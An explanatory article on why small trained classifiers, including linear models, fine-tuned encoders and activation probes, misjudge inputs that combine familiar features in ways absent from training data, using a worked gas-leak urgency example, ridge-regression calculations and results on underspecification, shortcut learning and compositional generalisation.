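# Small trained classifiers on unseen feature combinations, and their repair with targeted data

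## Small classifiers and the combinations their training data leaves out

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes: email into spam and not spam, chest X-rays into pneumonia and normal, customer messages into departments. Most classifiers are built by a training algorithm, which adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with a set of labelled examples. Many classifiers in daily use are small, meaning they were trained on only a few dozen to a few thousand examples. A small classifier can do very well on its test and still give unreliable answers on ordinary-looking inputs, often because those inputs combine familiar properties in a way that no training example did.

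Suppose a gas supplier wants to sort customer messages into "urgent" and "can wait", and an employee labels 50 of them by hand. The 25 urgent messages all report a danger, such as smoke from a boiler, and are all angry. The other 25 ask about bills and appointments, and are all polite. A classifier trained on these messages sorts all 50 correctly. Then a customer writes to apologise for the bother, mentions a smell of gas in the kitchen and asks whether someone could have a look when convenient. The classifier may well label this message "can wait", though any employee would call it urgent.

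The example is invented and tidier than a real mailbox, but real mailboxes can have a similar pattern. Werner, Tapuc and colleagues (2020), in *How angry are your customers?*, found a considerable difference in sentiment between software-support tickets that escalated and tickets that did not. Someone who trains an urgency classifier on such an archive will have urgent examples that are mostly angry.

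### Features, scores and thresholds

A feature is a property of an input that a classifier could use. The two features that matter here are whether the message reports a danger and whether its tone is angry. A combination is one value for each feature, such as "reports a danger, polite tone".

In the simplest classifier each feature becomes a number, 1 if the message has the property and 0 if it does not. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

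score = σ(w₁ · danger + w₂ · angry + b)

The score is the number a classifier computes for an input. A threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a class, with "urgent" above it and "can wait" below it. The threshold is chosen separately from the weights and can affect results considerably. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on children's chest X-rays and compared a threshold of 0.5 with one picked on validation data. Changing the threshold while keeping the same weights changed balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) by 0.090 on average.

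Training adjusts the weights to give urgent messages high scores and the others low ones. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which adds −log(score) for each urgent message and −log(1 − score) for each of the others, so confident wrong answers add the most. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 4 and b = −2.5, an angry danger report gets σ(2.5), about 0.92, and a polite billing question gets σ(−2.5), about 0.08, so the classifier labels all 50 training messages correctly. The polite gas-leak message gets σ(1 − 2.5), about 0.18, so the classifier labels it "can wait".

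Other weights fit the 50 messages equally well, which researchers call underspecification. With b at −2.5, any w₁ and w₂ that add up to 5 give exactly the same scores on the training set. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes training favour some of these solutions over others. The most common form, L2, adds a multiple of w₁² + w₂² to the cross-entropy. This sum of squares is 25 when the whole weight of 5 is on tone, 17 when the weights are 4 and 1, and 12.5 when both are 2.5, so for a given total the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. With equal weights, the gas-leak message gets σ(0) = 0.5, right on the threshold, because of the penalty and not because of anything in the 50 messages.

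Builders choose the strength of the penalty. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) used one fixed, moderate setting for their linear spam and honesty detectors, whereas a search in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) selected a penalty about 25 times weaker.

### Why the test set has the same gap

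Builders usually set aside part of the labelled data before training and count how many of those inputs the classifier gets right. This is an in-distribution test when the held-out inputs come from the same source as the training set. If the gas supplier draws 20 more messages from the same mailbox, it will again get angry danger reports and polite billing questions. A classifier with the weights above will sort all 20 correctly, but so will one that uses tone alone.

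*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem for language datasets. If data collection leaves systematic gaps, a random split puts the same gaps in the training and test sets, and a simple rule can do well on both. The paper gives the example of a well-known collection of sentence pairs. In both its training and test sets, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the first sentence implies the second.

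Same-source scores are most clearly misleading when the features have nothing to do with the task. Vangala and colleagues trained another classifier on only the X-rays' file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 within the pool of training images but 0.496, or chance level, on the dataset's official test images. The test images differ measurably from the pool, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

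The damage varies with how the data was collected. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) examined classifiers of encrypted network traffic. On one collection, an existing classifier's macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally) fell from 0.996 to 0.640 when no recording session appeared in both the training and test data. On a second collection, separating the sessions made practically no difference. Such overlap is common. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 time-series datasets and found that in 41 of them, the training and test data shared a source or contained exact copies of the same data.

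### Three kinds of small classifier

Large language models can now classify text from a written instruction alone, but methods trained on labelled data often still do better. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 published papers and replaced each paper's own predictor with a commercial model that needs no training. The replacement did as well as the original on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original method had the paper's labelled data to train on. The most common reason it fell short was a labelling convention that the class name does not convey, which is probably true of a company's own idea of "urgent". Three kinds of small classifier are in use in 2026.

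The oldest is the linear model, which computes the weighted sum described above. For text, its features are usually words and short word sequences, with less weight on those that occur in most messages (a scheme called TF-IDF). For tables, they are columns, such as the age of an account or the number of earlier complaints. Linear models sort texts by topic, route tickets and flag sensitive documents, and they are very fast. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026), a linear model on ordinary processors classified 40 to 486 times as many texts per second as a small language model on a graphics card. It was trained on about 10,000 labelled texts per task, roughly the number it needed to match a 27-billion-parameter language model without task-specific training on topics. On product reviews, it did not match the larger model.

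A fine-tuned encoder starts from a neural network already trained on large amounts of text or images, which converts each input into a list of numbers. Fine-tuning adds a small output layer and adjusts the network on the labelled examples. This approach suits message routing, triage and medical images, and the earlier training helps the encoder learn more from a small number of labels. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared an encoder with a linear word model on support questions that included a three-level urgency scale. With 143 labelled rows, the encoder got 74.3% of the test items right and the linear model 52.6%. With 2,818 rows, they got 86.9% and 85.9%, too small a difference to show which was better. Label counts vary widely in practice. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) lists clinical text tasks with between 254 and 19,460 training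 samples, and Vangala and colleagues fine-tuned their image encoders on 4,420 X-rays.

A few hundred labels are not always enough to train a small classifier. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained linear models and a biomedical encoder on 700 patient messages that a language model had sorted into four levels of urgency. The best of them reached a macro-F1 of only 0.378 on 300 messages with human-checked labels. Errors in the training labels may partly explain the low score, since Zhou and Li changed 38% of the language model's labels on those 300 messages.

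An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. Training changes only the probe's weights. Because the language model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation, which makes it attractive for monitoring. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that led to probes in Google's live service. Probes can also be trained with few labeled examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, puts the number needed at tens to hundreds. His probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 synthetic examples, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed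 350 or more. Tyagi and Heimersheim used as few as 1 to 10 examples of spam, together with 1,750 harmless emails.

For all three kinds of classifier, a test drawn from the same source as the training data can overstate performance. On a Polish content-safety task, *Baszta* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.868 for a linear word model and 0.911 for a fine-tuned encoder on validation data, but 0.462 and 0.496 on a separate collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studies probes using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The probability that a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one was 0.997 on test prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 when a whole dataset was kept out of training. Six of the datasets held only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identified one of these datasets also identified the label, much as tone does at the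 gas supplier.

### Counting the combinations

Laid out as a table of its two features, the gas supplier's training set fills two entries out of four:

| | Angry tone | Polite tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports a danger** | 25 messages, all "urgent" | empty (the gas-leak message belongs here) |
| **Reports no danger** | empty (a furious complaint about a late bill belongs here) | 25 messages, all "can wait" |

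A combination is unseen if it has no training example but each of its feature values occurs somewhere in the training set. Both empty entries in the table are unseen combinations. For example, the 50 messages include danger reports and polite messages, but no polite danger reports. Coverage is the share of relevant combinations that have at least one training example, which here is 50%. The features in such a table are the analyst's description of the data. An encoder or a probe has no input labeled "angry tone", but its training set can still lack the same combinations.

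McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) worked on a closely related task in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* and took care over the combinations of features in their training data. The first training messages they had a language model write relied too much on particular words, so they had it vary tone, length, language and style. Their published high-stakes samples include a measured question about a network intrusion and an outraged complaint about a construction site. The low-stakes samples include a cheerful remark about heritage recipes and an exasperated outburst about where to have dinner.

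A training set can easily cover the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, but ten such features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each further feature doubles the count. Sixty examples cover at most 60 of the 1,024, or 5.9%, and only if no two examples share a combination. Even if all combinations were equally frequent, it would take about 7,700 random examples on average to see each one at least once, and real data are far from even. Some combinations will be impossible or of no interest, so coverage counts only the relevant ones.

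A classifier trained on only a few of the possible combinations can still classify the rest correctly. This ability is called compositional generalisation, which *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes as predicting "unknown combinations of known concepts". *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) considers two features with n values each, where the training set has k combinations for every value. That leaves n(n − k) combinations unseen, or 80 out of 100 for n = 10 and k = 2. The paper proves that k = 2 can be enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right, assuming that the encoder represents an input as a sum of separate vectors, one per feature value, and that those vectors are sufficiently independent. With two yes-or-no features, two combinations per value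 would cover the full table, and the gas supplier's training set has one per value.

### Unseen values and noisy labels

An unseen feature value can look much like an unseen combination. In this case, the input has a property that occurs nowhere in the training set, such as a message in Welsh when all 50 training messages were in English. Kramár and colleagues found this problem with prompt length, where probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones. They improved the results by changing how the probe pools the activations of many words, without adding long prompts to the training set.

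The other is random label noise, where the employee occasionally clicks the wrong button. Noise affects combinations that the training set does contain, and correct labels on similar messages can outweigh it. When Khan and Misri replaced 10% of their training labels with random wrong ones, accuracy on the test set changed by 0.2 points, within the margin of error. At 20% it fell by 3.4 points. It fell by 7.4 points when each wrong label was the option most easily confused with the correct one, because such errors are consistent and don't cancel out. These are single runs, and every test item came from the same generator as the training data, so the results measure the harm from wrong labels only for combinations that have labels. Another thousand messages from the gas supplier's mailbox would average out the employee's mistakes but would not fill either of the empty entries.

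## Why the training data does not fix the answer on an unseen combination

A classifier scores every input, including those with a combination of features that never appears in the training data. No label directly constrains the score for such an input, so it depends on choices that builders rarely consider part of the task, such as the units of a feature or the form of a penalty. The gas supplier's 50 messages are simple enough that this effect can be calculated exactly.

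### The polite gas leak, calculated

Ridge regression is the easiest method to solve by hand. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors plus an L2 penalty. Let x₁ be +1 if a message reports a danger and −1 if it does not. Let x₂ be +s if the tone is angry and −s if it is polite, where s is the scale of the tone feature. The target is +1 for "urgent" and −1 for "can wait". The classifier predicts "urgent" when the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0 and "can wait" when it is below 0.

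In all 50 messages the danger, the tone and the label have the same sign. Every message therefore has the same squared error, and training minimises

50(w₁ + s·w₂ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₁ = 50/(50(1 + s²) + λ) and w₂ = s·w₁. The polite gas-leak message has x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −s, so its score is

w₁ − s·w₂ = 50(1 − s²)/(50(1 + s²) + λ)

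With λ = 1, three scales for tone give three different answers:

| Scale of tone (s) | w₁ (danger) | w₂ (tone) | Score of an angry danger report | Score of the polite gas leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.98 | +0.79 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.80 |

The classifiers with s = 1, s = 3 and s = 1/3 all label the 50 training messages correctly, but they score the polite gas leak differently. With s = 1 it scores exactly 0, which favors neither label, because the danger and the politeness cancel out. With s = 3 it scores −0.80, a confident error almost as far from the threshold as the training messages' scores. With s = 1/3 the classifier gets the message right, but only because tone was recorded in larger units, which makes its numbers smaller.

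A scale of 3 can arise without anyone choosing it, since customers probably have more ways to sound angry than to report a smell of gas. Suppose the classifier has one word feature for danger and nine for anger, such as "disgraceful" and "unacceptable", and each anger feature is +1 in every angry message and −1 in every polite one. Ridge regression gives all ten features the same weight, so the polite gas leak again scores −0.80, with one feature counting for "urgent" and nine against it.

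Changing the penalty has similar effects. At s = 3, replacing w₁² + w₂² with w₁² + 9w₂² moves the gas leak's score from −0.80 to 0, and using w₁² + 81w₂² moves it to +0.79. Without a penalty, every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fits the data perfectly, and the gas leak's score can be any number. Training still returns one of these pairs. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights in small steps, finds the pair that gives a score of exactly −0.8.

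The score at s = 3 is still −0.80 after training on 5,000 messages of the same two kinds instead of 50, and longer training doesn't help either. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), a study of linear networks that learn relations between items, distinguishes two reasons a network may do poorly on new combinations: it may be learning slowly, or the training facts may not determine the relation. The gas supplier has the second problem.

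The choice of input features can matter as much as their scale. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the function sin(x). Between −π and π, a ninth-degree polynomial is so close to sin(x) that noisy training data may not be enough to tell them apart. At x = 2π, however, the polynomial is about 11.9, while sin(x) is 0. Networks that differ only in their feature map (the transformation of the input before it reaches the network) can have indistinguishable losses on the same training data.

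### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Even if one of those predictors has learned the intended rule, the pipeline may return another, because their held-out performance is the same. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The gas supplier's classifier is a small example of such a system, since its 50 messages supply one equation, w₁ + s·w₂ = 1, for two unknown weights.

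Forecasting an epidemic involves a similar equation. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. If cases grow at a rate of 0.3 a day, D could be 1 day with β = 1.3, or 10 days with β = 0.4. About 3% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 40% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early infections and found that the starting value for D determined the forecast. Some forecasts fitted the early data identically but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

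D'Amour and colleagues give an example from medical genetics that is closer to a text classifier with many overlapping words. Genetic risk scores are usually linear models, and many of the variants they use as features are almost perfectly correlated with one another. Researchers commonly sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each. The team built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The scores performed about equally well on British participants like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on a group from other backgrounds. A score's rank on the British test data was a poor predictor of its rank on the other group (rank correlation 0.135). The team also found that changing only the random seed can produce such differences between deep networks.

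*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives a formal definition of underspecification. Among all the models that a given architecture can represent, it considers the largest set that have low error on the training data and on validation data from the same source, but give different answers on inputs from elsewhere. The degree of underspecification is this set's share of the whole space of models. The definition requires any two models in the set to disagree on nearly every outside input, which is too strict if taken literally, because three yes-or-no classifiers cannot all disagree with one another about the same message. The definition is therefore more useful as a description of the problem than as a quantity to compute.

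Teney and colleagues give the example of a dataset with birds in nature and cars in cities. A classifier can usually label these photos correctly by recognising either the object or the background, but the two methods give different answers for a bird in a street. The labels could refer to either one, and in other tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, colour or texture may be the right feature to use. Someone therefore has to specify which feature matters, because a validation score on photos from the same dataset cannot settle it.

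### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in general. For the gas supplier, tone is a shortcut. A classifier can rely on a shortcut for two reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the shortcut improves accuracy on the training source. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that the photo does not contain, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the test. Better optimisation or more photos from the same clinics would only have strengthened the classifier's reliance on the ink.

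In an underspecified problem, using the shortcut as well as the intended feature does not improve accuracy on the training data. Either danger or tone alone is enough to sort the gas supplier's messages perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues describe such cases as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference that means some combinations have no chance of appearing in the data. The remedy is to add the missing combinations, or other information that favours danger over tone.

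A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the training data contains the informative combinations. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 numbers each. One number, the right feature, was +1 or −1 and always agreed with the label. Another, the shortcut, was +10 or −10 and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, although the right feature alone would have given 100%.

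In about 100 of the training examples, the shortcut disagreed with the label. The classifier got these right by using the noise, which in 300 dimensions varies enough to identify each example. New examples of this kind had different noise, and accuracy on them fell to about 30%. Because the shortcut's values were ten times larger, a small weight on it had a large effect, so relying on it kept the sum of squared weights low. This is the same effect of scale as in the ridge calculation. Puli and colleagues also observed shortcut dependence in neural networks and with an explicit L2 penalty.

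They propose training losses that push every example towards the same margin, which is how far its score is on the correct side of the threshold. In their linear setting, they prove that a classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the right feature, provided there are more examples than features. This would not help the gas supplier, because every pair of weights with w₁ + s·w₂ = 1 already gives all 50 messages the same margin, whether the weight is on danger or on tone. The method needs some examples on which the two features disagree.

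Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the training labels from how easily a model can extract it from the input, which they call availability. In their experiments, linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer was enough to bias a model toward available features. Linear models can still have this bias when scales are very unequal, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues. Predictiveness and availability are also related in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which uses its own mathematical measure of availability, found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label rose. When a dataset has several shortcuts, that measure can miss one that the network learns later than another.

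### What a classifier can do with familiar parts

So far each feature had a single weight, but some richer models are also restricted to a kind of addition on unseen combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) found this in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* for a broad class of models that can fit any training labels.

Their inputs consist of parts, each with a fixed set of possible values, such as content (danger or no danger) and tone (angry or polite). A fixed transformation, for example a very wide neural network with random weights, converts the input into a long list of numbers. Training adjusts only a final layer of weights, starting from zero. Such a model is a kernel model, which means that its score for a new input x depends on how similar x is to each training example xᵢ:

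score(x) = a₁·K(x, x₁) + a₂·K(x, x₂) + … + aₙ·K(x, xₙ)

Here K is the similarity of two inputs after the transformation, and training sets the coefficients aᵢ. The central assumption is that K depends only on how many parts two inputs share. "Danger, polite" is then equally similar to "danger, angry" and "no danger, polite".

With two parts, an unseen combination shares at most one part with any training example, since sharing both would make it a seen combination. Let k₀ be the similarity of inputs with no part in common and k₁ the similarity of inputs with one. The score of an unseen combination is then the sum of three terms:

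- k₀ times the sum of all the coefficients, which is the same for every unseen combination
- (k₁ − k₀) times the coefficients of the training examples that share its first part
- (k₁ − k₀) times the coefficients of the training examples that share its second part

The second term depends only on the message's content and the third only on its tone, and no term depends on the two together. But on a training example, the input's similarity to itself adds a term for that specific pair of content and tone, which lets the model fit any labels it is given.

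For the gas supplier, the sum does not depend on k₀ or k₁. The angry danger reports have positive coefficients, and the polite billing questions have equally large negative ones. A polite gas leak report shares its content with the danger reports and its tone with the billing questions, so the terms cancel and the score is exactly 0, however many layers the random network has. Lippl and Stachenfeld extend the result to models in which sharing one part counts more than sharing another. The ridge classifier with s = 3 is such a model, and its tone term outweighs its content term.

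Inputs with three or more parts allow something more. The model can also use a value for any smaller group of parts that occurred together in training. Suppose messages arrive by email or through a web form, and the training set has polite danger reports by email but none through the form. The score of a polite danger report from the web form is then

f(danger) + f(polite) + f(form) + f(danger, polite) + …

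with a further term for any other pair that the training set contains. What the model learned about politeness and danger together can carry over to the new channel. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity: on an unseen combination, the model adds up one value for each part and each group of parts that it saw in training.

The coverage of small groups of feature values is therefore worth knowing, as well as the coverage of full combinations. The 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features contain only 180 pairs of values. If the label depends on no more than two features at a time, a training set that covers those pairs could in principle be enough to determine the label on unseen combinations, though the model may still learn the wrong effects for the pairs.

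### "Not good", where adding fails

Some labels cannot be written as a sum over parts. For example, a classifier of short product reviews might be trained on "bad" with the target −1, "good" with +1 and "not bad" with +1. An additive model fits all three perfectly by giving "bad" the value −1, "good" the value +1 and "not" the value +2. It then scores "not good" as 2 + 1 = +3, which puts it in the wrong class with three times the score of "good".

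The training set contains every word but only three of the four combinations. The additive rule and the correct rule, in which "not" reverses the meaning, agree on those three and differ only on the fourth. A linear word model that also uses two-word sequences has the same problem. It could have a feature for "not good", but no training example contains the phrase, so training with an L2 penalty leaves its weight at zero.

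In logic, this pattern is called an exclusive or, where a review is positive if it has either the word "good" or a negation, but not both. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that their models can handle "and", "or" and "neither" on unseen combinations, because these only require adding the parts and applying a threshold. The models can memorise every training example of an exclusive or, but they cannot systematically get unseen combinations right. Anyone building a classifier can therefore check whether one feature ever reverses the effect of another. If it does, no number of examples from the other combinations will lead a model of this kind to the right answer.

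The polite message about a gas leak is an easier case. Danger makes a message more urgent whatever its tone, so an additive rule can give the right answer. The difficulty is finding the right values for that rule.

### The memorisation leak

A kernel model can get unseen combinations wrong even when the true rule is a plain sum and the training data determines it. Lippl and Stachenfeld show this with an addition task. Each input is a pair of symbols, each symbol has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the target is the total. The training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol belongs to a small set of anchor values. If 0 is the only anchor, the training set has 17 of the 81 pairs. These determine the value of every symbol, so a person could work out the other 64 totals.

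The model gets the training pairs right but underestimates the unseen ones, all by the same factor. If the possible values and the anchor values both average zero, its answer for an unseen pair is m times the true total, where

m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of anchor values, and S is the salience of a single part, roughly the share of the model's internal representation devoted to it. With two parts, S lies between 0 and 0.5, and the remaining 1 − 2S is devoted to the specific pair.

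With S = 0.4, a fifth of the representation encodes specific pairs. One anchor value gives m = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and three give m = 1.2/1.4 = 0.86. An unseen pair with the values 3 and 4 has a true total of 7, but the model outputs about 4.7 with one anchor and 6.0 with three. m equals 1 only at S = 0.5, where the representation encodes nothing about specific pairs.

The model's answer for an unseen pair is incomplete because training favours small weights. The model can fit a training total using the values of the two symbols or a memorised value for that pair, and the sum of squared weights is smallest when it uses some of both. An unseen pair has no memorised value, so that part of the answer is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorisation leak.

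Shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor does not change any class if the threshold is 0, but it brings the scores of unseen combinations closer to the threshold, where a slight change of wording may change their class. With any other threshold, the shrinking itself can change the class. If the task were to flag totals of 6 or more, the model with one anchor would miss the pair above. Memorisation doesn't correct the class of "not good" either. With S = 0.4 and no similarity between phrases that share no part, the same kind of model gives it about +1.65, which is lower than +3 but still the wrong class.

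Deep networks trained in the ordinary way show the leak too. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digit images, and two other image architectures on pairs of photos. Each kind of image had a hidden value, and the networks' predictions of the total for unseen pairs were too small but rose roughly linearly with the true total. When the digits were further apart in the image, the convolutional networks encoded them more separately and underestimated less. A larger set of anchors also helped, as the formula predicts. Adding fully connected layers worsened results on unseen pairs, which fits the finding that deeper random networks use more of their representation for full combinations.

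*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) finds that memorising rare examples helps a model that can combine what it has learned, because the model can use their features in new combinations. The proof covers a linear setting, and the experiments use small networks. The paper also describes cases where memorising can do harm, such as when rare features happen to be correlated with the label. A rare feature that occurs only in urgent messages would be an example.

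A stronger penalty, often used to limit memorisation, can worsen a model's predictions on unseen combinations. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, trained models to compare nine ranked items. The training set had every pair of neighbours in the ranking, plus one exception in which item 6 beats item 4. The kernel model learns a rank for each item and a separate memory of the training pairs. The exception pulls the learned ranks of items 1 to 3 down and those of items 7 to 9 up. With a strong enough penalty, the model wrongly predicts that item 7 beats item 3.

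Cheng and Lippl saw the same reversal in a linear classifier on top of a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on results of games between invented sports teams. As they increased the L2 penalty, accuracy on items 3 and 7 fell below chance. Accuracy on items 1 and 3, which are on the same side of the exception, also fell, but never below chance. An L2 penalty usually helps on new data from the training source, so a builder who tunes it on such data may pick a value that causes errors on unseen combinations, and the validation score would not show them.

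### The shortcut bias

The other failure Lippl and Stachenfeld describe occurs when gaps in the training data turn a harmless feature into a shortcut. Each input in their task consists of a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature determines the category, and in context 2 the second feature does. Each feature has six values, three of which indicate category A and three category B. In the hardest version, the training set leaves out every input whose first feature indicates B and whose second indicates A.

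| First feature, second feature | Correct answer in context 1 | Correct answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | A | A |
| A, B | A | B |
| B, B | B | B |
| B, A (held out) | B | A |

Each row stands for nine combinations of feature values. In the full table, context does not predict the answer, since each context has as many As as Bs. With the last row held out, the rule "A in context 1, B in context 2" is right for four of the six remaining entries, or two thirds of the training data, but wrong for both held-out entries. A model that relies on context will therefore do worse than random guessing on the held-out row.

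The model could learn the correct rule, because the training set contains every pairing of a context with a feature value. It could add a value for "context and first feature" to a value for "context and second feature", and set each value to zero in the context where that feature is irrelevant. Whether it does so depends on its internal representation. Each kernel model that Lippl and Stachenfeld tried got either all or none of the held-out inputs right. On the hardest version, a model succeeded only if pairs of parts were salient enough relative to single parts. The models that failed put large weights on the context alone and memorised the training examples that the context did not explain.

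Performance depends heavily on how many combinations are missing from the training set. If the training set leaves out only four of the nine combinations in the last row, context predicts 9/16 of the training data, or about 56%. With one of the nine left out, this falls to 51%. Many more kinds of representation succeeded on these easier versions. On images, the deep networks were likewise above chance on the two easier versions and below chance on the hardest.

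The gas supplier could create such a shortcut without noticing. Suppose household messages are urgent when they mention a danger, and business messages are urgent when they mention lost production. If the archive has no messages that mention lost production without a danger, household messages will be urgent more often than business messages in the training data. A classifier could then learn to treat business messages as less urgent in general, and would make its mistakes on the kind of message that the archive lacks.

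### What the theory assumes, and where networks differ

The two main assumptions behind the results about addition are that the internal representation stays fixed while only the last layer learns, and that the similarity of two inputs depends only on which parts they share. Real networks violate both to some degree.

Ordinary training changes the representation, and in the convolutional networks that learned addition, it substantially changed the salience of single parts. Networks with a higher S at the start still tended to underestimate less, but the amounts did not follow the formula for m. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore claim to explain the kind of error that deep networks make, but give no bounds on its size. Fully connected networks whose representations changed a lot during training computed the unseen totals perfectly when the anchors were −4 and 4, with all other values in between.

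Changing representations also allow some networks to go beyond addition. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks to judge whether two items belong to the same group, so that A = B and B = C imply A = C. This task has the structure of an exclusive or, and their kernel models could not solve it for unseen pairs. Networks that started with very small weights could, because single units came to respond in the same way to all items of a group. A convolutional network given images of two digits failed when the digits overlapped, but improved as they moved apart. So the "not good" error comes from a particular way of learning, and other ways may avoid it.

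The assumption about similarity fails in most practical representations. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 image models trained to encode each property of an image separately. Averaged over many tasks, the models' answers on unseen combinations were still close to a sum over parts. But a higher S was not associated with smaller errors, so the theory of the memorisation leak did not help predict which of these models would do well.

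Prior knowledge may help language models on unseen combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld deliberately exclude any prior knowledge that some parts resemble others, but an encoder trained on large amounts of text has processed "not good" many times and may represent it much like "bad". Cheng and Lippl found that prior knowledge affects the results of fine-tuning. Their language models generalised better from comparisons of poker hands that followed the real odds than from comparisons that reversed them.

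The theory therefore describes some of the three kinds of small classifier better than others. A linear word model has fixed features and can only add their weighted values, so the calculations above describe it closely. An activation probe with a linear readout also adds, but the activations it adds may already encode what two words mean together. Fine-tuning an encoder changes the representation itself, so the classifier's behavior on an unseen combination has to be measured.

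## How large the failures are and what reduces them

The most systematic measurements of performance on unseen combinations come from image classifiers, because researchers can generate a picture of any combination and choose which ones to leave out of training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh did this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, which also contains the proof about two combinations per value. Their pictures have two labelled features, such as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit, and the classifier has to name both features of a new picture. Each feature has n values, and each value appears in k combinations in the training set. In the main experiments, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from random starting weights.

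### Three digits in three colours

With n = 3 and k = 2, the training set covers six of the nine combinations. For the digits 0, 3 and 6 in red, green and blue, it could look like this:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | seen | seen | unseen |
| **3** | unseen | seen | seen |
| **6** | seen | unseen | seen |

Accuracy was close to 100% on new pictures of the seen combinations. On the unseen ones, accuracy on the digit fell to roughly 22%, below the 33% that guessing among three digits would give.

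Colour probably explains why the network did worse than guessing. Every blue digit in the training set above is a 3 or a 6, so a network that relies on colour will treat blue as evidence against 0, but the only unseen blue digit is a 0. The same applies to the red 3 and the green 6. This is a small version of the shortcut bias that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe.

In every dataset, the classifiers lost little accuracy on at least one feature, from 3% (the orientation of some invented shapes) to 17% (the hue of an object), but much more on another feature of the same pictures. A classifier that handles one unseen combination well may therefore fail on another.

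### More examples or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues then enlarged the training sets, to as many as 120,000 pictures, without adding any combinations. They set k to 1, so that each digit always had the same colour, just as every urgent message at the gas supplier is angry. With four times as many pictures, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on seen ones.

With k = 1, more pictures could hardly have helped, because none of them shows whether a label refers to the shape or the colour. A test with k = 2 on photographs of real objects is more informative, because its training set separates the two features. Adding more photographs of the same combinations did not help there either, but adding more combinations did.

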